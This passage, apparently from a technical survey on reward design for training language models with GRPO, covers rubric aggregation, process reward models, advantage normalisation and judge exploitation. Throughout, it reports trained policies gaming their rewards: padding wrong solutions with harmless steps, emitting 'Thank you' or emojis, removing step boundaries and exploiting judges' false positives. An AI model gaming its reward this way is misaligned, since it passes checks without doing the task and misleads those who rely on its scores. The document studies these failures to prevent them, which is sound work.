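| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With the weighted sum, a weak penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to where it started. ProRubric with β = 0.01 is a more useful compromise, since it gains 3.9 points of coverage over the untrained model and loses 6.1 points of appropriateness. At β = 0.04, ProRubric led by 4.3 points of appropriateness, less than the 5-point minimum the researchers had set before the experiment.

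Part of the collapse came from a missing label. The researchers added one fixed criterion requiring the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Coverage did not fall. The researchers did not count the new criterion as part of their method because it is nearly the same as what the doctors' criteria check.

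#### Other subjects and other judges

For a comparison across subjects, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers on four general criteria, including whether they addressed the main request first and avoided unhelpful material. The table shows the change in scores from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
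| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the original criteria or rating the whole checklist recovered at most 3.2 points, against 7.5 for ProRubric. Most of ProRubric's gain therefore came from rewriting the criteria into new group descriptions rather than from changing how they were aggregated. Science rubrics require substantive steps, such as a particular derivation, and just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. The policy instead gained reward by adding correct but unrequested material.

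Writing improved even under the weighted sum, and the study does not establish why. A weighted sum also suits tasks where the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the scientific literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

No clinician scored the trained policies' answers. On HealthBench's set of doctor-labelled responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the doctors almost as well as the doctors agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure that balances both kinds of error). It did worst on criteria for complex responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's group descriptions, which might have favoured that method, but using another model's descriptions instead changed appropriateness by less than 2 points.

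A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored every alternative above the weighted sum and below the untrained model. It gave the grouped original criteria 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3, so ProRubric's small advantage over plain grouping depends on the judge. When the judges compared whole medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose ProRubric's policy over the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80% of the pairs it decided.

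### Fewer distinct rewards

A weighted sum of 25 equal yes/no criteria can take 26 different values. Combining the criteria into four all-or-nothing groups reduces that to at most 16, and a single all-or-nothing verdict allows only two. With fewer possible values, responses are more likely to get equal rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses do. If each of eight responses has a 5% chance of passing a single verdict, all eight fail 66% of the time.

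When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged the whole checklist into one verdict, all responses received the same reward in 63–66% of the sampled groups. Appropriateness matched the usual ProRubric's, but coverage was 1.5 points lower, which is consistent with a weaker training signal. Yu and colleagues removed some uninformative prompts in advance by keeping only those on which at least one of eight trial responses got no credit on an essential criterion. This filter removes prompts the model always passes but keeps those it always fails.

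On prompts that the model always fails, a gate that sets the reward to 0 gives no credit for coming closer. A designer could instead cap the reward for failing responses at a low value and let their rewards vary below it. In the emergency-care example, however, the rewards for replies that all miss the decision would then differ only because of minor items. GRPO would favour the most padded replies, and a low cap would not weaken this effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

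## Rewarding individual steps and passages

When every sampled answer to a maths problem is wrong, a final-answer check gives GRPO no signal. Labels on individual steps can still distinguish a solution that goes wrong in its last line from one that goes wrong in its first. A step classifier, which most papers call a process reward model, takes the prompt and the response up to the end of a step and outputs the probability that the step is good. A step can be a sentence, a paragraph or one action by a web-browsing agent.

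Step labels also let the algorithm compute a separate advantage for each step of a response, usually based on the step's return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards.

The designer must still choose how to combine the step labels. A rubric's number of criteria is fixed before the policy generates a response, but the policy determines how many steps the response has.

### Padding a wrong solution

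Suppose a wrong solution has three steps, which the classifier scores at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The policy adds six harmless remarks at the end, such as "Let us restate what we know", each scoring 0.95. A correct solution has three steps that score 0.9 each.

| Rule | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Wrong solution with six remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 1.50 | 7.20 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
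| Last value | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the sum, every remark adds 0.95 to the reward. Under the mean, each new remark adds less, but the padded solution still overtakes the correct one after 24 remarks. Under the last-value rule, one remark at the end is enough. Padding never raises the product or the minimum. The classifier's scores are correct, since the remarks are harmless and the faulty step has a low score, so the problem is how the scores are aggregated.

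If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product also tends to be lower for longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five give 0.90, so a policy can raise its reward by merging or omitting steps. The minimum score depends only on the worst step, so correcting one of two equally bad errors doesn't raise the reward.

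Adding up step rewards is safe if no step can earn a positive reward, because an extra step can then never raise the total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the logarithm of each step's probability, which is never above zero, as a possible reward. The sum of these logarithms equals the logarithm of the product of the probabilities.

### Is a harmless step a good step?

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a step classifier on about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The remarks in the example would be neutral.

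Neutral steps caused trouble even without reinforcement learning. In an early phase of the labelling, each solution continued from a step that the labeller had marked positive, or from a neutral step if none was positive. Many solutions became "endless sequences" of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress toward an answer.

The third label let Lightman and colleagues postpone deciding whether such steps count as good or bad. They tested both options by having the classifier choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct.

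| Treatment of neutral | Product of step scores | Minimum step score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference, 0.8 points, amounts to four problems. However, the model that wrote these solutions had not been trained against the classifier, so it had no incentive to write neutral steps, as a trained policy would. Suppose a step restates the problem, and the classifier gives it a 4% chance of being positive, 94% of being neutral and 2% of being negative. The step scores 0.98 if neutral counts as good and 0.04 if it counts as bad. If the solution's reward is the product of its step scores, counting neutral as bad would remove 96% of the reward for this one step, even if the restatement helped.

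The classifier's training data also stopped at the first negative step in each solution, so its scores for text after an error are less trustworthy. This is another reason to avoid the last-value rule.

### What happened when the scores were summed

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. To label the steps automatically, they had another model write eight continuations from each step and counted the step as good if any of them reached the right answer. A pointless step after sound reasoning therefore also counts as good, because the problem can still be solved from there.

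In one experiment, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.1. Each step earned the probability the classifier gave it, and a correct answer earned 5 points, so six steps at 0.95 were worth more than solving the problem. The policy learned to write many short steps, eventually just one word or an emoji each. One response began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, continued to "Step nothing", which scored 0.13, and earned 146 points in total. The classifier gave the later steps low scores, but a probability is never negative, so even those steps added reward.

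Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two repairs. **Clip** replaces each score p with min(p − η, 0), where η is a threshold. If η is 0.9, each remark in the example earns 0 and the wrong solution totals −1.2 with or without them. **Delta** gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last earns only the reward for the final answer. For a solution with K steps, the step rewards add up to

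(p_1 − p_2) + (p_2 − p_3) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1} = p_1.

Each score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first score remains in the sum. In the example, the total is 0.9 no matter how many remarks follow.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the policy always writes its most likely next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
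| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Final answer plus standardised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Final answer plus standardised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Final answer plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer plus Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but the step labels added little to the final-answer check. Across six models, using Clip and Delta together changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with the final-answer reward alone. When the models instead sampled their answers at random, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

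The study also scored padded versions of a correct solution. Using the mean step score instead of the total did not remove the incentive to pad, because a version that repeated the last sentence enough times scored higher than the original.

### Potential-based shaping

Telescoping rewards are older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing which policy is best. Their method gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

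γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra rewards for a whole response add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If the designer sets Φ(end) to 0, this total is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cannot change which response is best.

Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.5, and the potential after each step is that step's score. The wrong solution receives rewards of 0.4, −0.7 and 0.2 for its three steps and −0.4 for ending, for a total of −0.5. With the six remarks added, the first receives 0.55, the other five receive 0, and the reward for ending is −0.95 instead of −0.4. The total is still −0.5.

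The zero at the end is essential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes it as the only requirement on the potential when episodes have a finite length. If the designer left out the charge for ending, the remarks would raise the total from −0.1 to 0.45. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward of another form may make a worse policy optimal. (Positive rescaling of the reward is the exception.)

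#### How Delta differs

Delta telescopes too, but it subtracts the later score from the earlier one. Under potential-based shaping, the return that the algorithm uses to judge a step is the final-answer reward minus the potential before the step. Every possible next step shares that potential, so the classifier's scores cannot change which one is best. Under Delta, the return is the final-answer reward plus the step's own score. A remark that scores 0.95 earns a higher return than a useful step that scores 0.80, unless the useful step raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points (5 × 0.03 = 0.15). Padding no longer accumulates reward, but the policy still has an incentive to choose steps that the classifier scores highly.

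#### What the guarantee leaves open

The cancellation that makes shaping safe also limits its use. If an algorithm adds all the step rewards into one score per response, as basic GRPO does, subtracting the group mean removes the shaping. The step labels can help only if the algorithm credits steps separately, and then they affect how the policy learns without changing the best policy. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, combines a difference of potentials with GRPO's normalisation. It uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward but claims no guarantee for the full method.

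Learning can still go wrong before it reaches the optimum. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which the potential falls with distance from the goal and returns to zero when the episode ends. At half the maximum distance, stepping into lava earns an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted total of shaping reward, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. A learner that has rarely reached the goal may not yet have seen enough of that reward to avoid the lava.

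### Crediting the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares credit based on the sum of step scores with credit based on the minimum. Its step classifier, trained on OpenAI's labels, gives wrong steps negative scores. In one training example, three planning steps came before six solution steps, some of which were wrong. Summed credit made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, which teaches a policy to plan without solving anything.

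Under the minimum rule, every step up to and including the worst one has the worst step's score as its return, and later steps have a return of 0. In the same example, this made all the steps less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong one. To implement the rule, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r_i by

exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

and then add up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At their setting of T = 0.1, the six remarks in the earlier example would raise the total from 0.224 to only 0.226.

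The study trained three models on about 8,000 maths problems. The "combined" runs used step scores on every problem and also checked the final answer on a random tenth of the problems. The figures are each run's average accuracy on five benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

| Model | Untrained | Final answer only | Minimum of steps only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
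| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Even when the run also included answer checks, training with summed credit collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%, well below that of the untrained 7B maths model. With the minimum instead of the sum, the policy matched the accuracy of training with final-answer checks on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many steps.

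The evidence for better final accuracy is weaker. Most of the combined method's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a small competition test where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%.

#### Hacks that survive the minimum

In every run that relied on step scores alone, the policy eventually hacked them, even with the minimum rule. In the main run this happened at training step 270. The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The classifier scores each step without information about whether anything follows, and a polite phrase contains no error. A response consisting of a single remark scored at 0.95 also gets a higher reward than the correct solution in the first table, under both the minimum and the product. Step labels don't record whether the response solves the problem, so the combined runs used answer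 checks to supply that information.

Another hack involved the boundaries between steps. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline, equal to the average score per step in the other responses, once for every step. Solutions with more steps therefore incurred this penalty more often. The policy stopped writing the blank lines that marked the end of a step, so the classifier treated the whole solution as one step. Calculating the baseline over tokens removed this incentive.

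Training can still collapse at some settings even with an answer check. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, training collapsed at step 365. Only four steps earlier, long, repetitive responses with correct final answers had begun to pass the check.

### Where step labels still help

A better classifier can delay hacking too. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a step classifier without human labels or known answers. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" markers between the steps of several solutions and used a language model's probabilities for those markers to estimate where each solution first went wrong. Policies still hacked this classifier in some runs, but less often and less severely than they hacked one trained on human labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was 4% higher than with a final-answer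 reward.

The same failure appears in agents that act over many turns. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO and a fixed weight on step rewards. After update 30, the step reward continued to rise while the reward for the finished task fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The final score was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the outcome alone, so the early step rewards improved it only slightly.

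Step labels are most useful when the final-answer check gives too little signal, either because the policy rarely succeeds or because most problems have no known answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, describes web agents that collected rewards for filling in form fields but never submitted the form. A hard gate, which rewards steps only after a successful submission, prevents this. However, an untrained agent that always fails then gets no reward for any step, which removes the advantage of step labels. The guide recommends a soft gate early in training and a hard gate once the agent sometimes succeeds, with rewards for safety and correct structure active throughout.

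## How normalisation changes the chosen reward values

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and trains on the result. This normalisation acts as a second mapping, applied after the one the designer chose.

With a pass/fail reward, this second mapping discards the chosen values. Suppose a share p of the responses in a group pass and earn a, while the rest earn a lower value b. The mean is b + p(a − b), and the standard deviation is (a − b)·√(p(1 − p)). A pass lies (1 − p)(a − b) above the mean and a fail lies p(a − b) below it. The division cancels a − b, which leaves

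advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p) and advantage of a fail = −√(p/(1 − p)).

Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore train the policy exactly as rewards of 10 and −10 would. The table shows the values the formulas give for a group of eight, and the values that rewards of 1 and 0 would give without the division.

| Passes out of 8 | Each pass | Each fail | Pass, no division | Fail, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
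| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

When only one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 times that of a pass in an evenly split group if advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, and 1.75 times without that division. The extra weight is useful if the policy has just solved a hard problem for the first time, but it also reinforces a wrongly awarded pass more strongly.

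Suppose the policy never writes a good response to a prompt, and the classifier wrongly passes 5% of its bad ones. About 28% of groups of eight will contain exactly one false pass, which will have an advantage of 2.65. Alongside six good responses, the same false pass would have an advantage of only 0.38. Classifier errors therefore have the most influence on prompts where the policy has no real successes. Larger groups strengthen the effect, since a lone pass has an advantage of 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64.

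Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. In large groups, it multiplies the gradient that raises a prompt's pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 when p is 1% or 99% and 2 when p is 50%. GRPO therefore gives a one-point gain in pass rate about five times as much weight at 1% or 99% as at 50%, whereas a designer who wants the highest average pass rate would weight it equally on every prompt.

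### Groups that teach nothing

If the responses in a group all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. A group of G responses contains both outcomes with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a response passes (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Make Sparse Rewards Count*).

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
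| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Zheng and colleagues varied the group size while keeping the total at 2,048 responses per training step. With larger groups, the policy learned the required output format sooner under every method they tested.

The experiments with Jev's thresholded verdicts showed that a threshold makes mixed groups rarer. A strict gate has a similar effect because it lowers the pass rate. Suppose each condition holds independently in half of all responses. With groups of eight, a gate that requires one condition produces mixed groups 99% of the time. This falls to 66% if the gate requires three conditions and 12% if it requires six.

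Adding a fine-grained second reward breaks the ties, but the division then magnifies whatever small differences remain. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LightningRL* while training models that can generate several tokens at once. Their reward combined correctness with speed. If every response in a group was wrong, only speed separated them, so the policy could learn to be fast and wrong. They kept a prompt only if at least one response was correct and the speeds differed by at least a set amount. Without this filter, training was slower and eventually collapsed.

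### Different labels, identical advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information when a reward combines several labels. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses scored on two pass/fail labels. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. The second group contains a response that passes both labels, but GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the formulas above. With the other version, they would be −1 and +1.)

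Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of operations:

1. Standardise each label's reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply the results by the designer's weights and add them.
3. Rescale the sums over the whole training batch.

After the second step, the group with totals of 0 and 1 still gets −0.71 and +0.71, but the group with totals of 0 and 2 gets −1.41 and +1.41. The third step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds labels. Runs without it sometimes failed to converge.

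Standardising each label separately can't recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses with verdicts of (1, 1, 0) on one label and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that every total is 1. They write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, which is true for each label separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

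### Tests of separate standardisation

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They ran each method five times with four responses per prompt. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison and tested the results on a newer version of the same benchmark.

| Study and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Correct format, GRPO | Correct format, GDPO |
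|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 1.5B | 48.5% | 50.4% | 81.0% | 97.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 3B | 52.6% | 53.7% | 88.8% | 96.6% |

The difference in reward scales probably explains part of this gain. In a plain sum, a correctness reward with a range of six points can outweigh a format reward with a range of one. *Two is better than one* (2026) found the same problem when combining a reward for format and agreement between answers with one for the model's own certainty. When the two rewards were standardised jointly, the one that varied more dominated, and accuracy peaked early and then gradually declined, whereas it stayed near its peak when they were standardised separately. A designer who knew the scales in advance could correct for them with weights, but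 GDPO does this automatically.

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult competition test. In the last row, the policy earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the length limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
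|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, gated length reward | 55.4% | 53.3% | 57.7% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row, but without the gate its accuracy never exceeded the untrained model's. Both methods first learned to write short responses, the easier goal, and correctness suffered. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. With the gate, changing the weight had more predictable effects. Even with separate standardisation, the designer therefore still had to specify which goal takes priority.

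In coding with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With three rewards, that share changed little, but the programs were shorter and had fewer bugs. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) independently compared GDPO with GRPO using seven rewards. GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three of four model sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest.

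### When a rare label overrides the weights

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that standardising each label separately replaces its weight w with w/σ, where σ is the label's standard deviation on the prompt. A label that rarely varies has a small σ, so its effective weight rises.

Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 1 to the right decision about emergency care and 0.5 to a reminder. In a group of 16 replies, eight make the right decision but omit the reminder, one includes the reminder but doesn't make the right decision, and seven do neither.

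| Reply | Weighted total | Joint standardisation | Separate standardisation | Mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Reminder only | 0.5 | −0.06 | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.10 | −1.13 | −0.53 |

Under separate standardisation, the reply that misses the decision gets the highest advantage because it is the only one that includes the reminder. GDPO's batch rescaling does not change this order. The other two methods keep the order of the weighted totals.

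*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general problem, in which a secondary label reverses the sign of the advantage set by the main one. It notes that a lower weight on the secondary label makes such reversals less frequent but does not rule them out. In the example, any weight above 0.26 on the reminder gives the bad reply a positive advantage. In a group of 64 with the same even split on the decision, the threshold is 0.13.

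When the labels conflict, their alternative shrinks the main advantage by multiplying it by 1 − tanh(α·|secondary|/|main|), where α is the secondary weight. This factor is always positive, so a response that fails on the main label can't rank above one that passes. Unlike a hard gate, it still lets the secondary label distinguish among the failures.

Group size and the type of reward determine how much the distortion matters. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that with yes/no labels and groups of four, σ is always 0.50 or 0.58 when the labels in a group differ, so the weights barely change. In groups of 64, σ can vary by a factor of four. With continuous rewards, σ can be arbitrarily small, so a judge's scores of 0.90 and 0.91 can carry as much weight as scores of 0 and 1.

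#### Opposite corrections

A label whose average reward is near its maximum keeps its full influence in any group where its reward still varies. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces that influence by multiplying each label's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the label's average reward, rescaled to run from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum, and γ sets the strength of the discount. At γ = 1, a format label with an average of 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight. In mathematics, the method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME. Most of the evidence comes from one training run per configuration.

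Zheng and colleagues make nearly the opposite correction. They measure a label's total signal by summing its squared advantages over the batch. Each group in which a label varies contributes the same amount, so a label that varies in few groups has little total influence, even though it can dominate those groups. To compensate, they divide the number of groups in which the most active label varies by the number in which the weaker label varies, and multiply the weaker label's advantages by the square root of that ratio, up to a cap. On the tool-calling task, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14–15 steps with their method, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO.

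For a format label that almost every response passes, the first method reduces the weight and the second increases it. The second method makes sense if the remaining failures matter; otherwise the first does. Whether they matter is a value judgement that can't be settled by standardisation alone.

When labels are correlated, adding their advantages counts what they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the overlap before adding. With weights of 1 and 0.3, their method makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, the method trained the policy away from the correct format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

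### Keeping the designer's total

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues omit the division to reduce a bias related to question difficulty. This also preserves the designer's weights within each group and the size of the reward differences across groups. The group with totals of 0 and 1 gets advantages of ±0.5, and the group with totals of 0 and 2 gets advantages of ±1.

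In the tool-calling experiment, omitting the division gave the 1.5B model an average accuracy of 29.3% over five runs, close to GRPO's 30.2%, but none of its answers had the correct format. This is likely because the division had strengthened the format reward. When the answers in a group tied on correctness, GRPO scaled up a one-point difference in format to a size similar to that of larger reward differences. Without the division, it stayed small compared with correctness differences of up to six points. If so, the failure was partly due to poorly matched reward scales, and a larger weight on format might have prevented it. The experiment covered one model and one task, so it does not show that omitting the division is generally unstable.

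CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total but divides it by a number based only on the correlations between the labels, so that labels with large scales do not dominate the divisor. All responses in a group share the divisor, so their order and relative gaps still follow the designer's weights. In the coding tests, CorrGRPO's average accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's, and it also beat GDPO at every model size.

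This result casts doubt on the idea that GDPO helps because it produces more distinct advantages. CorrGRPO's formula, like GRPO's, gives the group with totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as the group with totals of 0 and 2. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that under joint standardisation the optimiser cannot distinguish two responses with the same total, and treats this as a defect. But if the designer's weights express how much each label is worth, responses with equal totals should receive equal advantages, and separating them means using different weights.

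Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object to combining rewards at either stage. They argue that adding standardised advantages still implicitly weights the rewards, and that conflicting goals interfere with each other within the same update. Their method trains one version of the policy for each reward, plus one that learns the failures, and combines the token scores from all versions when generating text. The designer can then change the weights without retraining.

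On the science test GPQA, this method raised the share of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's answers that were both correct and properly formatted to 28.4%, compared with 8.7% for GDPO. Most of that gain came from better formatting. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this method reached 28.6%, GRPO with a plain sum reached 27.5%, and GDPO reached 26.8%. The comparison may understate GDPO's performance, since the formula that Liang and colleagues give for it rescales the sums within each group instead of over the batch. That would again give a group with totals of 0 and 1 the same normalised values as a group with totals of 0 and 2.

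In the run logs in *What Broke & Why*, four variants of GDPO failed to improve on a baseline that gated secondary rewards behind correctness. One ran out of memory, and *What Broke & Why* attributes the other three failures mainly to a diluted correctness signal or conflicts between rewards. The logs come from one project and don't include a controlled comparison, but like the AIME results, they suggest that a gate helps.

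A designer who wants to keep the chosen values and still control the size of the updates could subtract each group's mean from the weighted total and divide by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. The advantages would have the same relative sizes as in Dr. GRPO, so a format label with a small range would still have little effect unless the designer gave it a larger weight. The policy would also still learn nothing from groups with identical rewards.

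## When the policy exploits the classifier's mistakes

Developers usually measure a classifier's error rate on a fixed set of responses, but training the policy changes which responses the classifier scores. Passing responses become more common, including bad ones that pass by mistake, so most of the bad responses that remain are ones the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a judge passes every good response and 5% of bad ones. With a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a pass by 22,026.

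| Good responses before training | Good responses after | Bad responses after | Share of the remaining bad responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 83% | 99.9% |

The judge doesn't change during training, but its false-positive rate (the share of bad responses it passes) rises from 5% to 99.9%. On prompts where the starting model rarely succeeds, most of the trained policy's responses are bad but earn the full reward.

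Quality still improves in every row because this judge passes good responses more often than bad ones. Real training can do worse, because a reward based on the judge's probability can rank a bad response above a good one, and a policy that collapses onto a few passing responses may collapse onto bad ones.

### How far the error rate rises

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this rise on grade-school maths problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was their calibrated probability that the answer was correct. Before training, Wang set each judge's pass mark so that 80% of correct answers reached it, then tracked how many wrong answers also did.

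The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy that started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers passed, before training | Wrong answers passed, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
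| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Even the best judge's false-positive rate nearly tripled. Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted, a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

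In a control run that rewarded correct answers directly, the 0.5B policy ended at 32% accuracy. The judges therefore explain why this policy's accuracy fell to 9% or 2%, but not why it failed to improve. The correct labels raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any evaluation.

Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, policies exploited judges with a higher AUC less severely (rank correlation −0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, they also exploited the larger judge less severely. But AUC left much of the variation unexplained. OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same AUC, yet their final false-positive rates ranged from 76% to 89%.

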